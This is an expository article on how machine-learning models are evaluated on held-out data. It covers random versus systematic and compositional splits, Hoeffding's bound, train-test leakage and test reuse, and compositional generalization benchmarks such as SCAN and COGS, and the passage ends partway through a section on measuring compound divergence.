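# Random, systematic and compositional splits as tests of genuine novelty

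## What is a held-out test, and what does a random one establish?

In machine learning, a computer program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model can do well on those examples merely by storing them, so developers test it on other examples that they kept out of training. A good score on this held-out test is the usual evidence that the model will also work on new cases. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developers chose the held-out examples.

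Suppose a fruit wholesaler wants a program that recognizes fruit in photographs. The staff label 10,000 photographs with a colour and a kind, such as "red apple" or "green pear". They give 7,000 of the labelled photographs to the learning program as training data and keep the other 3,000 as test data. After training, the model labels the 3,000 test photographs, and the staff compare its answers with their own. If 240 answers are wrong, the measured error is 8%. The rule for dividing the photographs is called the split. *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (Catania, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) describes a ratio of 70 to 30 as usual. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

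In a random split, chance alone decides where each example goes. A systematic split withholds every example with a stated property, such as every photograph that shows more than five pieces of fruit. A compositional split is a systematic split whose test cases combine familiar parts in ways absent from training. For example, the model trains on red apples and green pears, and all the red pears are in the test. An adversarial split is designed to make the test data as hard for the model, or as unlike the training data, as possible. Instead of splitting the data, developers can collect a new sample for testing, separately from the original collection, for instance by photographing another 3,000 pieces of fruit.

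### What a random split guarantees

Let the true error be the share of mistakes the model would make over an endless supply of cases from the same source as the test data. The measured error differs from it by luck, because the 3,000 test photographs may happen to be a little easier or harder than the run of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, limits how far luck can reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and the true error differ by no more than

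√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of test cases, ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the risk of being wrong that the evaluator accepts. Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, states the inequality for quantities between −1 and 1. A test answer counts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, a range half as wide, which halves the margin. Allowing for luck in both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

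For 3,000 test cases and a 5% risk, ln(40) is about 3.69, which divided by 6,000 gives 0.000615, and the square root of that is 0.0248. The true error therefore lies within about 2.5 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, so the wholesaler who measured 8% can expect between 5.5% and 10.5%. A test of 300 photographs would leave a margin of 7.8 points, and 12,000 photographs would reduce it to 1.2. The formula does not depend on how the model works or how difficult the task is, so an evaluator can use it on a system that nobody understands.

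The guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the test cases are exchangeable with the later cases the evaluator wants to know about. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, which Barber defines formally as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same under every reordering. If the test photographs were exchangeable with next year's and the staff shuffled the two sets together, nobody could do better than guess which were which. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. Barber notes that Hoeffding's inequality also covers such cases for plain averages, such as an error rate.

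The second condition is that nobody used the test set to choose the model, because the inequality applies to a model that was fixed before the test data were used. Developers who try forty models on the same 3,000 photographs and keep the one with the lowest error have selected partly for skill and partly for luck, so that model's measured error is too low.

Shuffling secures only part of the first condition. It makes the test photographs a fair sample of the 10,000, but it doesn't make the 10,000 a fair sample of the fruit that will reach the warehouse next winter. The evaluator has to assume that the 10,000 represent that fruit, and defend the assumption on grounds other than the split.

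The bound does not apply to cases from any other source, even one that differs only slightly. Statisticians call cases from the same source as the training data in-distribution, cases from another source out-of-distribution, and a difference between the two sources a distribution shift. Catania and colleagues give an example from network security, where the task was to tell the traffic of hijacked computers from normal traffic and the available recordings represented real traffic poorly. Under random splits, the model's median accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was about 0.91. When the researchers filled the test set with connections unlike the others, it fell to 0.75, although a check for unfamiliar cases flagged only about 6% of the new test set, against 1% under random splits. The bound for a systematic split is calculated in the same way as for a random one but applies to different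 cases. For example, a test on crowded bowls of fruit bounds the error on further crowded bowls.

### Near-duplicates, reuse and the passage of time

Datasets tend to contain groups of closely related examples, such as six photographs of the same bowl or records of one patient's four visits. A random split puts members of the same group in both the training and test sets, and a model that has memorized the training examples recognizes the related test examples. Later cases will have no such close relatives in the training data, so the test cases are not exchangeable with those later cases.

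Overlap between training and test sets is an old problem that persists. Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, for almost ten years when *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reported that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had near-duplicates in the training set. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, a set of 128 collections of sequential measurements that is the standard benchmark for comparing methods in its field. In 41 of the collections, the test set is not independent of the training set. Seventeen of these contain exact copies, which in the worst case make up 67 of 180 test items. In the other 24, people or recording sessions are divided between the training and test sets in a way that does not suit the task. Another 65 collections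 lack the information needed for a full check, so the true count may be higher.

The remedy is to keep each clump of similar examples on one side of the split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, reduced every image to a 64-bit fingerprint and grouped images whose fingerprints differed from a central one by at most six bits. Under a random split of single images, 75% of the test images would have had a group mate in the training data. Splitting by group reduces that share to zero.

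Overlap also distorts comparisons between models, because some benefit from it more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, planted copies of test rows in the training data of tables of records. With 10% of rows duplicated, the standardized gain was three times as large for decision trees, which can store individual cases, as for naive Bayes, a simple method that mostly cannot. *Refnd* (2026) contains a similar finding for peptides (short chains of amino acids). In one random test set, 1,494 sequences closely resembled a training sequence and only 231 did not. A neural network's lead over a simple linear model in predicting how well peptides kill microbes was 0.065 (in units of correlation) under the random split, about three times the 0.022 that remained once the overlap was gone.

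Reusing a test set breaks the second condition, and in theory this can severely weaken the guarantee. If developers fix k models in advance and test them all, the term ln(2/δ) in the margin becomes ln(2k/δ). This has a mild effect, since testing a thousand models on 3,000 cases widens the margin from 2.5 points to 4.2. But developers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next. When choices depend on earlier scores, the margin can grow to the order of √(k/n), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). For a thousand tries on 3,000 cases, that is more than 50 points, which amounts to no guarantee. Statisticians therefore advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers published them online, according to the Max Planck Institute's essay.

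Researchers have since measured much less harm than theory allows. In the best-known study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, which arises when developers tune their models to the old test set; a distribution gap, which arises when the old and new images differ in kind; and sampling error, which for 10,000 images is about one point at most.

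The latest models lost the least accuracy. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunity to tune. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This pattern is evidence against Roth's interpretation of the drop as inflation through reuse. Recht and colleagues could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. A slight difference in how people selected photographs appears to have contributed more to the drop than a decade of tuning did, even though the experiment was designed to avoid such a difference.

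Other evidence agrees. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one test set but were finally ranked on another. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, in which models are fitted to the chance features of one data set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation, that competing models resemble each other. If they mostly make the same mistakes, testing a thousand of them amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent tries.

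In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct experiment, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. They chose each model's training settings twice, once by its score on a separate validation set, as textbooks require, and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, and on some tasks the inflation was detectable with only about three settings to choose from. Yet in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10 it gained nothing, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings, and the rankings barely changed. Roth found a more consistent effect across 2,047 data sets. Choosing among models by test score raised their AUC by 0.040 on average, and raised it in 92% of the data sets. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is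 guessing and 1 is perfect.) However, half of those data sets have fewer than about 1,900 rows, and Roth attributes most of the gain to luck, an effect that shrinks as the data grow. Reusing a test set seems to be a real danger when the test is small or the score itself must be accurate, and a lesser one for rankings on large tests. Language models have brought a cruder form of reuse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some can reproduce complete test questions and answers they saw in training, which a later section discusses.

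Time undermines the first condition even when the test set is clean and unused, because the cases that matter come later than all the data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes six models that predict a ship's fuel consumption from records taken every second. A random split puts records from just before or after nearly every test record into the training data, so the model only has to fill in the gaps between records it was trained on. Under that split, every model had similar training and test scores, which developers often take as a good sign. When the researchers trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the rest, the training and test scores of the models built from decision trees diverged, and the ranking of the two families of models reversed.

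The size of this effect varies a good deal. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random splits with tests on later days for models that predict ad clicks. The random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 when measured from one starting date and made practically no difference from another. Roth found an average overstatement of 0.023 on data sets with real change over time and almost none on the rest. A random split cannot show which case applies, because shuffling removes the time order needed to tell.

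Splitting by date can still put records of the same drive or loan in both the training and test sets. With the cut-off at the 80% mark, *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found this overlap for 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans in its records. Whether this is a problem depends on how the model will be used. A company that will keep monitoring the same machines may want them in both sets, while a lender assessing new borrowers needs to test on later records from borrowers who are not in the training set.

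### The case for random over standard splits

In many fields, researchers reuse one standard split instead of drawing a new random split for each study. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that this practice makes some systems look better than their rivals when they are not. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers had trained taggers on sections 0 to 18 of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested them on sections 22 to 24.

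Gorman and Bedrick could run six of nine published taggers, and they confirmed the published ranking on the standard split, where every difference between two systems was statistically significant. They then split the same text at random twenty times. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger, which had beaten the earlier LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, was significantly better in only one of the random splits and scored lower in two. On a version of the text with corrected labels, it was never significantly better and scored lower in fourteen. They concluded that the improvement was an accident of the standard split. They suggested that researchers unconsciously adapt their systems to the one test set they all share, and that journals rarely publish a system that fails to beat the record on it.

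This argument is persuasive for comparing systems on one kind of text, and the remedy of many random splits with a correction for multiple testing is sound. But it does not show that random splits give the right level of accuracy. The taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick suspected that this came from shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and once in the whole test set. Shuffling spreads the sentences of such a document across the training and test sets, so the model trains on vocabulary from the same articles it is tested on, which is a mild form of the clumping problem. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also make systems look better than they are, and a later section examines their evidence. Dhar,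 Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, treat the question as having no single right answer, since the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

### Four senses of "new"

All of these tests use cases that are new to the model, but "new" can mean at least four things.

Novelty can mean an unseen example, such as one more photograph of a red apple. It can mean an unseen combination, such as a red pear for a model that has trained on red apples and green pears. SCAN, a test made of artificial commands (described in the next section), withholds such combinations. Novelty can also mean an unseen component, such as a quince for a model that has trained on none. The taggers' scores on the standard split show how much harder unseen components can be. The best of the six taggers reached 97.7% on all words and 92.9% on words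 absent from its training data, while the oldest reached 96.5% and 85.9%.

Finally, "new" can mean a situation the designers had not thought of. Suppose a market stall displays wax fruit. The wholesaler's staff never decided whether a wax pear counts as a pear, and their labels record colour and kind but not material. An unforeseen situation like this differs from past ones in a feature the designers had not considered. The feature that separates a split's training cases from its test cases is its axis of variation, and nobody can deliberately split along an axis they haven't thought of.

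A random split includes each kind of novelty only as often as it turns up by chance. If red pears make up one photograph in 10,000, a test of 3,000 will probably contain none, and a model that gets every red pear wrong can still score very well. That score is accurate as an average over the wholesaler's fruit, but it gives very little evidence about how the model handles red pears.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines system-centric generalization as a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered, and developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The two differ when developers build their own knowledge into a system. For example, an engineer might study a thousand photographs and write fixed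 rules for telling apples from pears. The program has learned from no photographs, so in a sense every one is new to it, but a test on those thousand would mostly measure what the engineer had noticed. A test of developer-aware generalization would need photographs outside the thousand. Chollet adds that the two definitions coincide if one counts the developer as part of the system.

Chollet also separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Someone who trains a classifier on photographs taken in many kinds of light knows that the light will vary, but not what it will be in the next picture. Chollet uses the term local generalization for handling such variation within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after plenty of examples. A random split measures this kind of generalization. Broad generalization covers unknown unknowns across a family of related tasks, including situations the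 system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends this to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Chollet argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark does not move it from the first category to the second if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can have the system practise them or build in knowledge that helps. New levels of a video game are not enough either if they come from a known level generator, because they are new samples from a familiar distribution. Chollet therefore asks for test tasks that are unknown to both the system and its developers. But a task that surprises the developers may be routine to the person who wrote it, so a system could pass a test of developer-aware generalization without meeting any situation that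 the test's designers had failed to imagine.

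## How do SCAN, COGS and similar tests hold out combinations?

Tests that hold out combinations grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They used the word systematicity for this link between understanding one combination of parts and understanding others made of the same parts. They argued that neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, could not explain it. Thirty years later, researchers turned the argument into compositional splits and used them to test much more capable networks.

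### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared native speakers with someone who learns a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book. The entries are independent, so this learner could know how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers build sentences out of parts, and that thoughts must have parts too.

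Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the reasoning with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system, such as a program that manipulates logical formulas, represents the sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and the other letters for the three people. The system builds this formula from the four symbols and a rule for arranging them. The same symbols and rule also produce I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", so the system's design guarantees systematicity. A neural network may instead represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity with no separate part for Ann, in which case its design doesn't guarantee that it can represent the second sentence.

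An older argument for the same conclusion started from productivity, the ability to think infinitely many thoughts, such as thoughts about John's daughter, his daughter's daughter and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes that a critic can dismiss this ability as an idealization, because people only ever have finitely many thoughts. Systematicity avoids this objection because it shows up in short, ordinary sentences, which also makes it easier to test.

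Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by imitating a symbolic machine. They objected that a network could just as well learn "John loves Mary" without "Mary loves John", so any systematicity would be luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, records two well-known replies. David Chalmers objected that the brain is itself a neural network, so the argument would also rule out systematic thought in people. Kenneth Aizawa and others replied that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells Aizawa's example of a machine that computes over the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. The machine's rules determine which strings it can form, and they could allow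 "John loves Mary" while excluding the reverse.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such an exclusion needs an extra rule, so a symbolic system is systematic unless someone adds one. This supports a weaker form of the argument, in which symbols make systematicity the simple case but do not guarantee it. The weaker form still motivates a test, because it gives a reason to expect ordinary networks to sometimes fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

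In 1994, Robert Hadley described what a convincing test would need. In the encyclopedia's account, he distinguished three grades of systematicity. A network has the weakest grade if it can handle "Mary loves John" without having been trained on that exact sentence. It has strong systematicity if it can handle the sentence even though "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. For strong semantic systematicity, it must also get the meaning right, not just distinguish grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Each grade amounts to a rule for dividing sentences between training and test, and a random split checks little more than the weakest grade.

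Such a test can answer only part of the original question. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored the four as a list would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four. Withholding bRa from training rules out the bare list, because a learner that only stores its examples has no entry for bRa. A network that passes has behaved systematically on that combination, but the test does not establish why it did so or whether it would do so on others.

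### SCAN

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The task is to translate simple movement commands into sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the outputs use six actions: JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

A small grammar generates every SCAN command. The four verbs and the two turns can stand alone. A verb followed by "left" or "right" means turning that way and then acting. "Opposite" means turning twice before acting, and "around" means turning in a full circle with the action after each of the four turns. These rules give 34 phrases. Each can be used alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

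In the SCAN command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second phrase is carried out first. "Walk around left" gives LTURN WALK four times, and "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The correct output is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Anyone who has worked out the rules can do the same for all 20,910 commands, including those they have never seen.

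Lake and Baroni tested recurrent neural networks, then the dominant technology for machine translation. These networks take in a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 configurations five times from different random starting points, and reported results for the best configuration in each experiment and the best one overall.

The first SCAN experiment split the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. The best overall network scored about 5% when trained on 1% of the commands (about 210), about 54% with 2%, and about 93% with 4%, so it needed surprisingly few examples to do well.

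The grammar helps to explain why the random split was so easy. Nearly every command is a pair of phrases, and there are only 102 phrases. Even a training set with 2% of the commands contains each phrase about eight times on average, and Lake and Baroni found that every one-phrase command in that test set also occurred in training. Most of the test therefore consisted of joining two phrases from training. A random split of SCAN will almost never leave a phrase out of training entirely, so a designer who wants to test that has to remove the phrase deliberately.

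The second SCAN experiment held out long outputs. Networks trained on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network on this test averaged 20.8% accuracy. The network that did best across the experiments averaged 13.8%. Almost all its successes were on the shortest test sequences, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

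Some of this failure came from networks ending their outputs too early. When the researchers forced outputs to be the right length, the network that did best on this split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the network that did best overall rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. The split also removes a combination from training. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so every phrase of that pattern is missing from training, although "jump around left twice" and "turn around left thrice" are there. Counting through the grammar shows that such phrases occur in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands. A low score on this split could reflect trouble with long outputs, trouble with the missing combination, or both.

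### Why "jump" failed and "turn left" did not

The third experiment came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with every command that didn't involve jumping, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test consisted of all the other commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", which corresponds to the red pear in the fruit example. To make sure the networks learned the isolated word well, Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations.

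When the researchers held out combinations containing "jump", the best network got 1.2% right. When they held out combinations containing "turn left" instead, the best network got 90.3% right.

The two splits leave similar gaps in the training commands but different gaps in the outputs. "Turn left" means LTURN, which also occurs in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left and jump left" (LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP). A network trained without "turn left twice" is therefore still trained on many longer sequences that contain LTURN. In the split that withholds "jump" from longer commands, JUMP occurs in training only as the entire output for a one-word command.

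Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal representations of the words. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15. So the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, and what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

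Even though the network succeeded with "turn left", its errors were odd. In a typical run it made 45, all on pairs of phrases in which one was either "turn left" on its own or "turn left thrice". It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the first would be unlikely to get the second wrong.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the "jump" test might be unfair, since the training data gave little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. The network had failed almost completely without them, but it got 38.3% of the remaining commands right after training on 8, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. The grammar allows more than 7,700 such commands, so 32 is less than half a percent of them. This is impressive learning from few examples,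 but it is unlike learning a rule, which should let a learner handle all the combinations once it has worked out how "jump" behaves. The results also show that the score depends heavily on how strictly the split withholds the combination.

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. The researchers added the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, a thousand times to the training data of an English–French network. The network then translated only one of eight simple variations correctly, "he is daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data. Eight sentences are too few to estimate a success rate, but they make it less likely that the "jump" result was specific to SCAN's artificial commands.

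### Other gaps in the same commands

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, suspected that the "jump" split had measured the wrong thing. In their view it mostly tested whether a network can quickly learn a good representation of a new word, which is a different skill from combining words it knows well. They designed four more splits of the SCAN commands in which every word in the test was thoroughly familiar, and they used the network that had done best overall in the earlier study. One network, trained on different selections from one set of commands, therefore has eight scores:

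| Withheld from training | Example of a test command | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.7% | Lake and Baroni |
| "Jump around right" | jump around right and walk | 98.4% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Turn left" in combinations | turn left twice | 90.0% | Lake and Baroni |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | walk opposite right | 47.6% | Loula and colleagues |
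| Any verb directly followed by "right" | walk right | 23.5% | Loula and colleagues |
| Outputs of more than 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 13.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| Any verb with "around right" | walk around right | 2.5% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Jump" in combinations | jump twice | 0.08% | Lake and Baroni |

The second and seventh rows are the most informative pair, since both tested the network on "jump around right". In the second row, training had included "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", so the network only had to put a different verb into a familiar pattern. In the seventh, it had trained on "around left" and on "right" but never on "around right" with any verb, so it had to assemble the pattern itself. In a further experiment, training on "around right" with just one verb, "look", was enough for the network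 to handle "jump around right" almost perfectly.

Both splits are compositional, but their scores differ by 96 points. The fifth row also shows that longer or more complicated commands were not the only source of difficulty, since "walk right" is simpler than the "walk around right" the network had trained on.

### COGS

SCAN covers only a small part of what people do with language. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to English. It asks a model to translate generated English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. SCAN's designers made a separate split for each gap, but Kim and Linzen put 21 kinds of gap into a single training set, so a model has to cope with all of them at once. They created 1,000 test sentences for each kind and also kept 3,000 ordinary sentences as a random, in-distribution test.

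One kind of gap concerns a noun that was only ever the subject of a sentence. The training set contains a single sentence with the word "hedgehog", such as "A hedgehog ate the cake". Leaving out the marks for "a" and "the", its formula is:

hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4) AND cake(x4)

The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counted from zero. The formula states that there was an eating event (x2) whose agent, the one who acted, was a hedgehog (x1) and whose theme, the thing acted on, was a cake (x4). In the test, the hedgehog becomes the object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The correct formula now makes the baby the agent and the hedgehog the theme:

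baby(x1) AND like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4) AND hedgehog(x4)

The training set includes the word "hedgehog" and thousands of sentences with other nouns as objects, but no sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. This tests for Hadley's strong semantic systematicity.

Eighteen of the 21 kinds are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. In some cases a noun changes its role. In others a verb changes its form, from "The crocodile blessed William" to "A muffin was blessed", or a word that appeared in training only as a dictionary entry has to be used in a sentence. The remaining three kinds are structural, meaning that the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned").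 The other two involve deeper nesting. Training sentences have at most two levels, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have three to twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained two LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and a small Transformer (the design behind today's language models) from scratch. The three networks averaged 96% to 99% on the ordinary test sentences, but on the 21 gaps the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. Scores on the gaps also depended on chance. Kim and Linzen trained each network five times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 8 percentage points on the gaps, compared with almost none on the ordinary test.

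The average hides very different results for different gaps. This selection shows the Transformer's scores, first with one training example of the critical word and then with 100:

| Gap | Example in the test | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb becomes passive | A muffin was **blessed**. | 99% | 99% |
| Object becomes subject | The **cockroach** ate the bat. | 87% | 86% |
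| Subject becomes object | The baby liked the **hedgehog**. | 31% | 86% |
| Subject becomes object (name) | A hero shortened **Lina**. | 30% | 54% |
| Isolated name becomes object | The child helped **Paula**. | 0% | 23% |
| Modifier moves to the subject | The cake **on the table** burned. | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% | 0% |

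More examples of the critical words raised the Transformer's overall score from 35% to 63%, but all the gain came from lexical gaps. None of the networks got above 2% on structural gaps in either condition. A Transformer nearly five times as large did no better overall, averaging 20% with a standard deviation of 26 points between runs.

The results on deep nesting call for some caution, because people also lose track of heavily nested sentences. But Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people can follow three to five levels, and the networks failed almost completely at those depths too. In 90% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network ended its output too soon, which resembles the trouble with long outputs on SCAN.

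The overall figure of 35% is an average that weights 21 kinds of gap equally, so it depends on how many are lexical and how many are structural. The same Transformer averaged about 41% on the 18 lexical kinds and zero on the three structural ones. If Kim and Linzen had chosen three lexical kinds of similar difficulty and 18 structural ones, the Transformer would have scored about 6% overall.

### The designers choose the gap

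These scores are for small networks from 2018 to 2020. Later models did far better on both tests, but the tests' design is not outdated. In each test, the designers choose which combinations to withhold, and the score measures success on those combinations.

Kim and Linzen chose which combinations to hold out of COGS's training data by asking which generalizations human speakers make. This gives their choice a rationale that a random one would lack, but COGS doesn't test whether a model has learned when not to generalize, which speakers also learn. English allows both "Jane shipped the cake to John" and "Jane shipped John the cake". It allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". For this pattern, COGS includes only verbs that allow both forms, as Kim and Linzen point out, so a model could apply the pattern to every verb without losing marks.

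*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) added another kind of gap with gSCAN. A simulated agent carries out commands such as "walk to the small red circle" on a grid of coloured shapes, so the right actions depend on the scene as well as the words. A shape that is "small" in one scene may be "big" in the next. A standard network got 98% on a random split. It got 93% when it had to push a heavy square that it had only ever pulled, and 24% when the target was a red square, after training with red circles and blue squares as targets. When the target lay to the south-west, a direction absent from training, it never produced the right sequence, although it had practised going south and going west. In 63% of those attempts it ended in the right row or column, but partly correct answers earned no credit.

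Ruis and colleagues also tried a method that creates extra training examples by swapping words that occur in similar surroundings. The method had done well on SCAN. Here it raised the score on red squares to 79% but did not clearly improve any other split. They concluded that recent advances on SCAN mostly exploited peculiarities of that test. Their experiment supports this for the one method they ran. For the others, they argued from how the methods work. One, for instance, relied on swapping a single verb for another, which they argued is not enough when changing a word can change the whole route.

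The argument over who has met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has also depended on the choice of gap between training and test data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met it. They had trained a Transformer on many tiny invented languages in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. In a new language, the network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and apply them in new combinations. It appeared to succeed on this compositional split.

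Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test languages were. They found that the languages paired words with meanings in new ways, but 179 of the 200 used a set of operations that already occurred together in one of the 100,000 training languages.

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples from Lake and Baroni's test language and changed only the final question. Of 100 randomly generated questions, the network answered 51 correctly however they assigned words to colours, and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. They suspect that people would do better but did not test people on the new questions, so the comparison with humans remains undecided. They also varied the operations. All the operations in training had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires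 copying it. When they retrained the network without operations that produce four discs, it became unreliable on those as well, although its training still included operations that produce three and five.

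## How can one measure how new a test set is?

SCAN and COGS withhold combinations that were chosen by hand, without a measure of how much the resulting training and test sets differ. Researchers have since proposed several such measures. One compares how the training and test examples are put together, another compares the functions they compute, and another uses where the test examples fall in a model's internal representation of the data. These measures can give conflicting results for the same test because each is based on a different description of the examples.

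### Atoms and compounds

The best-known measure comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues' *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They break each example into atoms, its basic building blocks, and compounds, which are combinations of atoms. A good compositional test should contain the same atoms as the training data in nearly the same proportions, but combine them differently. If the atoms differ too, a low score may only mean that some of the words were rare in the training data.

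Suppose the fruit wholesaler's training photographs are half red apples and half green pears, and the test photographs are half red pears and half green apples. The atoms "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" are equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No compound occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1.

Most splits lie somewhere in between. To measure them, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If pₖ is the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test, the coefficient is

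C_α = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all items and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5, calculated from the frequencies of the atoms

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1, calculated from the frequencies of the compounds

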